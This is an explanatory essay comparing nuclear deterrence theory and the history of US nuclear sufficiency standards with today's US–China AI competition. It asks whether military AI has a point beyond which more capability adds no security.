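# Absolute weapons, relative advantages and military sufficiency in nuclear and AI competition

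## Nuclear deterrence, AI competition and the question of enough

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Since the 1940s, some strategists have concluded that a state sure of its ability to retaliate gains little from further weapons, whatever its rival builds. The United States and China now compete to develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and officials, company heads and scholars often compare that competition with the nuclear one. The comparison is hard to extend to quantity because nobody has established how much AI a state would need before more of it stopped adding to its security, or whether such an amount exists.

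### Retaliation and survival

Defence means stopping an attacker's forces before they reach their targets. Nuclear weapons make this very hard, because even a few warheads that get through can destroy a few cities. Deterrence instead aims to influence the attacker's decision. If a government expects a nuclear attack to lead to the loss of its own main cities in retaliation, hardly any gain would justify attacking. Strategists call the opening attack a first strike and the retaliation a second strike. Goldstein and Salib, writing for the legal site Lawfare, treat the threat of a second strike as central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. When each side can retaliate in this way, the result is mutual assured destruction. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), this has limited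 conflict between great powers since the late 1950s.

Nuclear deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive a first strike. Suppose one state keeps 1,000 warheads at airfields and missile sites that its rival has mapped, and the rival can destroy 99 per cent of them in a surprise attack, leaving ten. A second state has only 200 warheads, but half of them are on submarines at sea that the rival cannot find, so at least 100 would survive. The smaller force is the better deterrent because at least ten times as many of its warheads survive. It is also safer in a crisis, since a government with 1,000 exposed warheads has a reason to fire them before it loses them, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack sooner. Analysts use the term "secure second strike" for the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy much of the attacker's society.

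The United States and Russia seek that security by spreading their weapons over three kinds of launcher:

- **Land-based missiles** stand in hardened underground silos or travel on heavy trucks. Crews can fire them within minutes and stay in close contact with their commanders. Silos cannot move, however, and an attacker with satellite photographs and accurate warheads can aim at each one. Trucks can move, but they have little protection against a nearby explosion.
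- **Submarines** hide in the ocean and are the hardest of the three to find. One vessel can carry enough warheads to devastate a country. Commanders have more trouble reaching a submerged crew, and a submarine in port is an easy target.
- **Bombers** are slow, and on the runway they are very exposed, so they need warning in order to get away. A government can send them up as a signal and still call them back, which it cannot do with a missile.

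Submarines, bombers and land-based missiles have different weaknesses, so an attacker would have to overcome all three at nearly the same moment. A method for finding submarines, for example, would not stop bombers already in the air.

The number of warheads a country has is therefore a poor guide to whether it can retaliate. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 warheads and China more than 600. Despite this roughly eightfold gap, deterrence depends on how many Chinese warheads would survive an American attack and reach their targets. Governments still care about the totals. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and President Trump wants a replacement that includes China. In November he, Xi Jinping and Vladimir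 Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought, though Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no plan for arms-control talks.

Military planners have never relied on retaliation alone. They have also prepared for counterforce, which means targeting an enemy's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. One reason is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm one's own country would suffer in a nuclear war. Defences such as missile interceptors serve the same purpose. The state pursuing damage limitation sees it as a sensible precaution, but its rival sees it as a threat, because every missile destroyed in its silo or shot down in flight is one fewer for the rival's second strike. Suppose a government believes it needs 100 warheads to reach their targets, and its rival builds defences that stop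 half of them. The government now needs to have 200 warheads left after a first strike. Even in the nuclear case, "enough" depends on what the other side can find, hit and intercept.

### The AI competition in late 2026

AI has no agreed unit comparable to the warhead. Discussions of its strategic importance tend to focus on two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither level has an accepted test, so two governments could disagree about whether anyone had reached it. Official American usage also makes the term "superintelligence" ambiguous. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes Trump's view that "super intelligence", or SI, is a more accurate name for AI, because the word "artificial" makes intelligence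 sound fake. In American government documents since then, the phrase can refer to AI of any strength.

Western experts generally put the best American AI models about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, as Volz and Metz (2026) reported for the New York Times in September in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, and the clearest American advantage is in specialised computer chips. Chinese companies are partly pursuing other kinds of progress, which Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy. Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gives a more defensive reason in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve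 humans, Bessent says* (2026), calling the American lead the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Washington supports the aim with export controls that allow China to buy nothing better than Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, and in November it also moved to restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. In 2017, China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to Volz and Metz, both governments regard the race as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage.

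In September 2026 the two governments also set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, although Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In November, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. These agreements cover how the two countries use AI and communicate about it, but they do not limit how capable either country's systems may become. Bessent said in the same interview that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with the competition.

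### How people use the nuclear comparison

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that the comparison to nuclear weapons has prevailed. She calls it "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the media. She cites a commission that advises the US Congress on China, which recommended in 2024 that the country fund a programme to reach advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. She also cites Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the following February. People who want more control over AI also draw on nuclear history, usually the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors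 check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian.

These borrowings come from different parts of the nuclear story, and they imply different things about racing. The Manhattan Project had a definite goal, a working bomb, and its leaders feared that Germany would build one first. Deterrence theory concerns the long period afterwards, when several states had the bomb and had to decide how many more to build. Someone who calls AI a new Manhattan Project gives a country a reason to hurry but doesn't say what it should do once it reaches its goal.

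Scholars use the comparison more carefully. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web and found 43 works that draw on nuclear history, theory or institutions to make recommendations about AI. Some study the years around 1945, when scientists and officials tried to control a technology they barely understood. Others examine strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, or domestic safety rules for industry. Hatz selected only works that use the nuclear analogy, so the count does not show how popular it is compared with other analogies. The review is better evidence of how scholars use the analogy, and two of its points bear directly on racing.

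Scholars in the review tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, not a weapon. They do accept that an arms race in military AI could develop inside the wider competition. There is some sign of one. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to build AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems to process information faster in a crisis. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a race for patents. In that model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

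Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, contrast two attempts to control nuclear technology by agreement. The Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, because it saw the plan as a way of preserving American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible, they argue, only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. They expect no similar basis for an agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would be. If they are right, the lack of an accepted notion of "enough" is a gap in theory that also hinders diplomacy.

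Hatz defends the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI against the complaint that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic competition and examples of failures to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if AI does not resemble a bomb. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. By the same standard, the idea of sufficiency seems worth testing on AI, even if it turns out not to apply.

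### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

The most direct objection to the analogy comes from Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a commentary for the magazine AI Frontiers. They argue first that AI has a broader range of uses. The most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is the nuclear weapon, whereas most uses of AI will probably be commercial, and many of the military ones will be tasks such as decision support. They also argue that access to AI is harder to restrict. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, and the states that control them can refuse to share. In their view, AI has no such ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, since a handful of firms dominate their design and manufacture, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their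 own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also criticize the analogy, but they count chips as a real similarity because few actors have the computing power to build advanced models. They think control fails later, once a developer has released a model and anyone can copy it.

Horowitz and Kahn's last argument matters most for racing. They write that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, because a state either has them or does not, and even the oldest and crudest bomb changes that state's position in the world. The value of AI is "continuous" and rises with performance, as it does for engines or aircraft carriers. They allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI binary too, though they regard superintelligence as an ambiguous and unproven idea.

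Their argument has force against its target, the proposal to govern AI through something like the IAEA. As an account of military competition, it needs two amendments. First, owning a bomb does not guarantee a secure second strike. A state with one crude weapon on a known airfield has passed Horowitz and Kahn's test, but a rival could quickly destroy that weapon. Between the first bomb and a force that can survive an attack, more weapons and better hiding places add security, so nuclear weapons also have continuous value over part of the range. Second, a continuous value can still level off. A town gains from each additional fire engine, but by less each time, and at some point the gain is too small to notice. To show that AI rewards endless competition, one would have to show that its military value keeps rising, or at least that falling behind is always a disadvantage. Klyman and Piliero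 make a claim of this kind in a table of differences between the two technologies, where they list AI as the only one that "has advantages that don't plateau". They give no argument for this entry, though it is probably the most consequential in the table.

By 1946, the American strategist Bernard Brodie had argued that a lead in atomic bombs would count for little once each side had enough to destroy the other. Today's leaders talk about AI as if a lead were all that mattered. An absolute advantage depends on reaching a threshold, while a relative one depends on being ahead. How far does this difference explain why states race in AI? And could a government ever have enough AI that it would be no less safe if a rival built more?

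## Absolute and relative military capability

Once a state has reached the threshold for an absolute capability, it is no less safe when a rival builds more, but a relative capability loses value in that case however much of it the state has. The sufficiency point is the level beyond which more of a capability adds little or no security. Absolute capabilities have a sufficiency point by definition, but relative capabilities may not.

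Whether a weapon is an absolute or a relative capability depends on how it is used. An aircraft carrier that has to defeat another fleet becomes more valuable with every improvement in performance, as Horowitz and Kahn wrote of carriers in AI Frontiers. But a navy that wants to evacuate its citizens from a country without an air force only needs a carrier good enough for the job, and it is no worse off if a rival launches a better one. Similarly, a nuclear warhead kept for retaliation against cities is the standard example of an absolute capability, but the same warhead aimed at an enemy's missile silos is closer to a relative one, because its usefulness depends on how many silos the enemy has built and how well it has protected them.

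### Brodie's argument of 1946

Brodie worked out the idea of nuclear sufficiency in two chapters of *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), a book by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues from Yale's Institute of International Studies. The book circulated as a draft in February 1946, about six months after Hiroshima.

Brodie estimated that one to ten bombs would effectively destroy any city in the world. The Hiroshima bomb had totally destroyed about four square miles, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed it, said the Nagasaki bomb would have destroyed ten if the city had been that large. New York covered 365 square miles, but ten well-placed bombs would end its contribution to the national economy without flattening all of it. Brodie also saw a limit to the value of bigger bombs. One bomb of the Nagasaki type would wipe out a small city, so a bomb fifty times as powerful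 could achieve nothing more there.

Brodie then argued that no defence would be good enough against atomic bombs. In 1944 Germany fired V-1 flying bombs at London for eighty days, and on the defenders' best day they shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England. London could withstand the four that got through, but it could not have withstood four atomic bombs. Brodie imagined 3,000 bombers, each carrying one atomic bomb and flying separately towards most of the 92 American cities with at least 100,000 people. Even with 9,000 fighters defending the cities, he thought it all too likely that few of the targets would escape. Distance gave little protection either. An air force could sacrifice a plane and its crew to deliver an atomic bomb, so the plane would not need fuel to return, and a bomber had just flown nearly 8,200 miles non-stop from Guam to Washington.

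Cheap destruction and weak defences could favour a surprise attack as easily as deter one, and Oppenheimer called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. In his second chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) replied that Oppenheimer was assuming an attacker with no fear of retaliation. That fear would make surprise much less useful. Retaliation did not have to be certain, because a good chance of it, or the attacker's belief in one, would be enough. Brodie concluded that armed forces, whose main purpose had been to win wars, must now exist mainly to avert them. But he did not take the ability to retaliate for granted, and called guaranteeing it the "first and most vital step" in American security.

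Brodie's view of numbers follows from these premises. If 2,000 bombs are enough for either side to destroy the other's economy entirely, he wrote, it matters relatively little that one side has 6,000 and the other 2,000. Once an attacker has destroyed the cities of about 100,000 people or more, each further bomb achieves much less. Spare bombs help to cover losses. A country that needs 500 hits and owns 5,000 bombs can succeed even if nine in ten fail. He thought more bombs were a luxury beyond some number, but that this number was impossible to specify for any given situation.

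Brodie did not conclude that countries would or should stop at that number. He called it "poor strategy" to halt production at the presumed critical level, because nobody could determine that level precisely in advance and contingencies might arise. He also expected governments to seek political credit for having the larger stockpile. Uncertainty about the level is compatible with sufficiency, since a cautious planner who thinks the country needs 2,000 bombs might build 3,000 and then stop. The pursuit of political credit is harder to reconcile with sufficiency, because the credit goes to whichever country has more bombs and no fixed stockpile can guarantee that lead.

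### Hurting an enemy without defeating its army

The economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nuclear weapons changed more than the size of the explosion. The political scientist James Fearon takes up the point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could inflict the greatest harm on the population. A nuclear state can destroy the enemy's cities while the enemy's army is still intact, or even while its own army is losing. Governments used to compare armies because each side's army protected what that side valued, but nuclear weapons can bypass that protection.

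In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) contrasts conventional and nuclear weapons and concludes that nuclear weapons offer security at reasonable cost. Conventional forces have to fight each other, so a government needs to know whose are larger and better. Waltz argues that because retaliatory forces don't have to fight each other, a state that can do unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack learns almost nothing about its safety by comparing its arsenal with its rival's.

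Robert Jervis set out the political consequences in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). The "nuclear revolution" is the idea that mutual vulnerability changed what military power can achieve. If neither superpower can protect itself from the other, neither can win a war in any useful sense, regardless of which has more weapons. Jervis therefore expected crises to be rare and the balance of forces to have little influence on which side got its way. He knew that officials often disagreed, and five years earlier he had published a book criticising American strategists for planning as if nuclear superiority still mattered.

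### A contest and a threshold

Two simple formulas make the difference exact. Economists who study conflict often describe a relative capability with a contest function:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here p is one side's chance of winning, x is its effort and y is its rival's. The exponent m measures how strongly an advantage in effort affects the result. Suppose two states, each with 100 drone squadrons, are competing for control of the air over a strait. If m is 1, each has a 1/2 chance of winning. If one state doubles its force to 200 squadrons, its chance rises to 2/3. With 300 squadrons its chance is 3/4, and with 400 it is 4/5. Each addition helps less than the one before, but the marginal value, y/(x + y)², stays above zero however large x becomes. If both states double their original forces, each still has a 1/2 chance but has paid for twice as many squadrons.

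For retaliation, let N be the number of warheads a state owns, s the share that would survive a first strike, and d the share of survivors that would get through the rival's defences. The state can deter an attack if

N × s × d ≥ T

where T is the number of arriving warheads that would make the attack not worth it. Suppose T is 50, half the force would survive, and 80 per cent of the survivors would get through. Then 40 per cent of the original force arrives, and the state needs 125 warheads. The 125th makes the difference between failure and success, and the 126th adds nothing.

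The table applies both formulas to the same numbers, which stand for squadrons in the contest formula and warheads in the threshold formula. It assumes extra warheads do not help the rival find or intercept more of the state's warheads.

| Own units | Rival's units | Chance of winning the contest (m = 1) | Own warheads that arrive | Enough to retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 40 | No |
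| 125 | 100 | 56% | 50 | Yes |
| 200 | 100 | 67% | 80 | Yes |
| 200 | 200 | 50% | 80 | Yes |
| 200 | 600 | 25% | 80 | Yes |

The bottom row has the same ratio as Brodie's 2,000 bombs against 6,000. A state that far behind would have only a one-in-four chance of controlling the air, but it could still retaliate.

Real thresholds are less sharp. Suppose one surviving missile submarine is enough to deter an attack, and each submarine at sea has an even chance of surviving. With two submarines, the chance that at least one survives is 75 per cent. With five it is 97 per cent, and with ten it is 99.9 per cent. An eleventh still adds about 0.05 of a percentage point, but few governments would think that worth the cost. These figures assume that each submarine's survival is independent of the others'. A new method of detection could expose all ten at once, so it helps to have bombers and land-based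 missiles as well.

How much a lead helps in the contest depends heavily on m. With m at 1, a 10 per cent lead in effort gives a 52 per cent chance of winning. With m at 5 the chance is 62 per cent, and with m at 20 it is 87 per cent. Nobody has established a value of m for AI. People who say that a small lead in AI would be decisive are in effect assuming that m is very high.

Competition over a purely relative capability does not have to escalate forever. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to each of two equal rivals. Each does best to keep spending until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by less than a dollar. With m at 1, each spends $25 billion. With m at 2, each spends $50 billion, so together they spend the entire value of the prize. In both cases they stop because more spending would not be worth the expense, even though neither has "enough" capability. Their chances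 of winning are the same as if each had spent $1 billion. The higher the value of winning, the more they spend, and if a government believes its survival is at stake, the only limit may be what the country can afford.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon compares intense conflict between major powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome and the stronger side can win even if it cares less about winning. He thinks the conflict becomes more like an auction when both sides have secure nuclear forces. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, or even some nuclear damage, and the side willing to accept more prevails. A state that is losing on the conventional battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about winning matters at least as much as the balance of conventional power.

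Fearon's main example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon argues, such a country would have been basically helpless against a determined major power unless another major power was committed to defending it. Its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, as long as enough of them could survive a first strike. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not noticeably helped it make Kim Jong Un stop developing his own. Kim plausibly cares more about staying in power than his adversaries care about removing him, which is a large advantage in a contest that works like an auction.

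North Korea is a less clear test of the theory than it looks. Nobody invaded it in the half-century between the Korean War armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006. It had a defence treaty with China, and, as Fearon acknowledges, Seoul is close enough to be dangerously exposed to a conventional missile barrage. The bomb therefore cannot explain all of North Korea's security. The case is better evidence that extra warheads add little, because the United States has achieved so little against North Korea with a far larger arsenal.

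A crisis between nuclear states can still be a relative contest, like an auction in which each bidder has to outbid the other. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues against Kenneth Waltz that if both governments know that neither wants a nuclear war, a bold one may try to exploit the other's caution, and the crisis becomes a test of nerve. A state may have all the warheads it needs for retaliation and still not know which side would give way over Berlin or Taiwan.

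### Keeping a force above the threshold

In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, attacked the belief that deterrence was more or less automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons. He wrote that to retaliate, a force must operate in peacetime at a cost the country can bear, survive the attack, receive the order once leaders decide to strike back, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences and destroy its targets despite any civil defence. If four-fifths of a force gets through each of the last five stages, only about a third gets through all five.

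A rival can make several of these stages harder. In the earlier example, half the warheads survive a first strike and the state needs 125. If the rival improves its detection of submarines so that only a quarter survive, the state needs 250. It could build the extra 125 warheads or spend the money on quieter submarines. Either way, it has to spend more to ensure that the same 50 warheads arrive.

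The Soviet Perimeter system shows how far a state may go to protect a single stage. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) reports that, by most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would look for a response from the General Staff and, if none came, transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to spread the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It was meant to make retaliation possible even if the leadership was dead, but this meant giving machines a larger part in starting a nuclear strike.

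Wohlstetter's argument implies that sufficiency is more expensive and less permanent than the word suggests, but it does not turn retaliation into a contest over numbers. A state has reason to add to its submarines if a rival can find more of them, even if the rival builds no warheads, but not if the rival only builds more warheads.

Protecting allies is harder to fit into the theory. During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons, although doing so could have led to the destruction of American cities. The Soviet and West German governments both knew that American retaliation was almost certain after an attack on New York but doubtful after one on Hamburg. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 per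 cent. Brodie had written in 1946 that only a great power that had reduced its own vulnerability could protect weaker states, though he was thinking mainly of the survival of its striking force. A protector that also wants to limit the damage to its own cities has a reason to invest in counterforce and missile defences, whose value depends on what the enemy builds. A government can therefore have more than enough warheads to protect itself and still doubt that it has enough to protect its allies.

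### Thresholds and contests in AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz described AI as an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon. Militaries can use it to direct machines without human supervision, interpret large amounts of data and help command forces. On this view, asking whether AI as a whole is absolute or relative makes as little sense as asking the same of electricity.

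Some military uses of AI probably have a threshold beyond which improvement matters little. Once an air force's AI predicts engine part failures accurately enough to prevent nearly all breakdowns, a better model saves very little, and it does not matter if a rival has one. In other uses, the two sides' systems work directly against each other. If drones fight drones, or one side's jammers try to block the other's radios, a system that was good enough last year may lose this year.

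Missile warning has features of both absolute and relative capabilities. A warning system must distinguish real launches from false alarms very reliably, and a rival's progress in AI does not in itself change how reliable the system must be. But if the rival learns to feed false data to the sensors, the system has to improve to stay as reliable.

A nuclear threshold may also affect how much risk governments take with AI. Horowitz argues that the more confidence a state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to put AI into its nuclear forces in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to accept that danger. Horowitz admits the evidence is still thin, because militaries have only begun to bring recent advances in AI into their nuclear systems. Confidence can also be mistaken, and he expects people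 to overrate some AI applications early on and underrate them after they have improved. If he is right about second-strike confidence, having enough of one capability could reduce the pressure to compete in another.

*Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, Moratto's (2026) commentary for Real Clear Wire, is much more sceptical about any stable level in AI. The version of the essay in Watts Up With That?'s *Infinite Friction* (2026) rejects the idea that strategic stability could come from "a static balance of power", negotiated as in the nuclear age. Moratto thinks a plateau can come only from control "of the continuum", which suggests that someone would have to keep winning. This contrast makes the nuclear plateau sound more static than it was, since Wohlstetter thought staying on it would take a lot of work. Moratto's argument fits AI for drones and jammers better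 than AI for engine maintenance.

Moratto's view could still be roughly right about how governments behave, because one general-purpose model can fill many of these roles. An air force may have had good enough AI for its engines for years and still want a better model for its drones. A government's demand for AI will then depend mostly on the uses for which no AI is ever good enough.

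## How the United States defined enough nuclear weapons

Brodie thought it impossible to say how many bombs were enough, but in the 1960s the US Department of Defense had to settle on a number. The armed services asked for new strategic weapons every year, and Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, needed a basis for deciding which to approve. He and his staff asked how much damage the United States had to be able to do in retaliation, and how many warheads that would take.

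### Assured destruction

On 3 December 1964, McNamara sent President Lyndon Johnson a Department of Defense memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. It defined assured destruction as the ability to destroy both the Soviet Union and Communist China as "viable societies", even after a well-planned surprise attack on American forces. McNamara admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter such an attack. But he thought it reasonable to assume that the Soviet Union would cease to exist as a national society if it lost 25 per cent of its people and more than two-thirds of its industry. He wrote that any industrialised country would find such losses intolerable, so the threat of them should be an effective deterrent.

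McNamara also used this standard to judge spending. The United States had to meet it in full, with high confidence. After that, he would accept more missiles or bombers only if they contributed enough to damage limitation to justify their cost.

The best-known version of the standard is slightly lower. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven, who had run the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith put the requirement at destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the book, they called this a "judgment" by the Secretary of Defense that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. They did not claim to have worked out what Soviet leaders feared.

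### Where the curve flattens

McNamara's memorandum includes estimates of what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities. Each warhead would explode with the force of a million tons of TNT. The estimates assume a Soviet population of 240 million with little protection against radioactive fallout. The last column below shows the extra deaths per extra warhead in each row.

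| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per extra warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 38,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 23,000 |

The first 400 warheads would kill 68 million people, nearly 30 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy almost three-quarters of Soviet industry. Another 400 would kill 26 million more people but destroy only another 3 per cent of industry. Adding 800 more, for a total of 1,600, would have about the same effect as adding the second 400.

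The returns diminish because an attacker would hit the largest cities first. The 50 largest Soviet cities had 18 per cent of the country's people and 52 per cent of its industry. The next 150 had only 12 per cent of the people and 21 per cent of the industry. Beyond about 850 warheads, the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Brodie had predicted this pattern in 1946, and the Pentagon could now quantify it.

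However, the curve does not show where to put the threshold. Industrial damage levels off quite sharply between 200 and 400 warheads, but deaths do not. Another 400 warheads, for a total of 800, would kill about as many additional people as the Soviet Union lost in the Second World War. Interpolating between the table's rows gives a requirement of about 330 warheads to kill 25 per cent of the population. Lowering the threshold to 20 per cent would cut that requirement by a third, to about 220.

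Soviet defences could also change the number of warheads the United States needed. The Pentagon estimated that 400 warheads would kill 28 per cent of the Soviet population, but only 21 per cent if the Soviet Union built fallout shelters for everyone. With those shelters, killing 25 per cent would take about 560 warheads. Shelters alone could therefore have raised the American requirement by more than two-thirds.

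These figures also count only the warheads that reach their targets, so a country has to own more. McNamara's staff calculated how many Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, it would take to attack about 150 cities that held a quarter of the Soviet population and two-thirds of Soviet industry. With no other weapons, the United States would need 540 launchers, or 950 if the Soviet Union defended 15 cities against missiles and aimed 300 of its own missiles at the Minuteman force.

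### A reason to refuse weapons

For the five years from 1966, the services proposed spending $46.8 billion on strategic forces, air and missile defence, and civil defence. McNamara recommended $26.9 billion. One of the most expensive items he opposed was a fleet of 200 new bombers, which would have cost between $8.9 billion and $11.5 billion.

His case against the new bomber relied on the diminishing returns from additional weapons. After a Soviet first strike, the missiles already authorised could still kill 105 million people and destroy 78 per cent of Soviet industry. Sending the existing bombers as well, with about 600 weapons, would kill another 10 to 15 million people but destroy only another 1 or 2 per cent of industry, because those weapons would fall on towns of 10,000 to 20,000 people. A new bomber was also an expensive way to meet the standard. Against existing Soviet defences,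 a force of only new bombers would cost at least $6 billion over five years, compared with $2.6 billion for Minuteman missiles and $1.8 billion for the old B-52 bombers with a new missile.

Damage limitation had no such threshold, since almost any extra spending might save some lives. The Pentagon estimated that a Soviet attack in the 1970s would kill 163 million of 210 million Americans if the government did nothing more to protect them. Spending about $5 billion on civil defence would reduce deaths to 120 million. Even if the government spent $30 billion and the Soviet Union delayed its attack on cities, 41 million would die. McNamara argued for a limit on grounds of cost. If the United States tried to protect 80 per cent or more of its people, the Soviet Union could cancel the gain by building more missiles, at much lower cost.

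In 1966 McNamara said that a country could reach a point at which more military hardware added no security, and that "we are at that point", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's digest of his views, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966). By his own standard, the United States had passed that point some time before. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. Assured destruction gave him a reason to stop adding weapons, but he did not use it to justify removing the surplus.

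### Nixon's strategic sufficiency

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, when the Soviet Union was quickly catching up in missile numbers. Asked about his aims, he said that "sufficiency" was a better term than superiority or parity, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* he never again raised superiority as a goal. The word was politically convenient because, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) explains, the Soviet government would not accept American superiority in the coming arms talks, while sceptics of those talks in Washington would object if Nixon gave it up.

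Two members of the White House staff, Laurence Lynn and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, set out what sufficiency should mean in a memo to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger recommended that the National Security Council endorse four criteria at its meeting on 18 June 1969, as a note to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* (1969) records. Six days later, Nixon's decision went out as National Security Decision Memorandum 16, or NSDM 16, the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969). For planning purposes, the United States should:

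1. have high confidence that its second strike could deter an all-out surprise attack on its strategic forces;
2. make sure that the Soviet Union would have no incentive to strike first in a crisis;
3. prevent the Soviet Union from being able to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage in the United States than it would suffer itself;
4. deploy defences that would keep the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low.

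The criterion on retaliation is close to McNamara's standard, but without the percentages. Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs, *JCS and National Policy 1969–1972*, has a section on sufficiency headed "Old Wine in a New Bottle". That heading seems fair for the retaliation criterion, but less so for the criteria on crises and equal damage.

Under the crisis criterion, how a force was based mattered as much as its size. The United States could have enough submarines to retaliate and still fail this test if it kept hundreds of bombers on a few open airfields. Buying more bombers for the same airfields would only make those airfields a more valuable target.

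Equality of damage was a bigger change, because it made part of sufficiency relative. McNamara's memorandum also estimated the deaths from a Soviet attack on American cities, assuming ten-megaton warheads. 400 of these could kill 143 million Americans, while 400 American one-megaton warheads could kill 68 million Soviet citizens. That was enough for assured destruction but less than half the number of American deaths, and even 1,600 American warheads would kill only 118 million. On these figures, the United States could not have equalised deaths just by adding one-megaton warheads. It would have had to protect its own population or destroy Soviet weapons before they were launched, and how much of either it needed would have depended on what the Soviet Union built.

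### Kissinger on superiority

By 1974 Kissinger was also Secretary of State and was negotiating a second agreement in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Critics led by Senator Henry Jackson argued that the Soviet Union could use its missiles' heavier payloads to gain an advantage in a nuclear war. In Moscow that year, Kissinger lost patience and asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*. He also asked what it meant politically, militarily or operationally when both sides had so many weapons, and what anyone could do with it.

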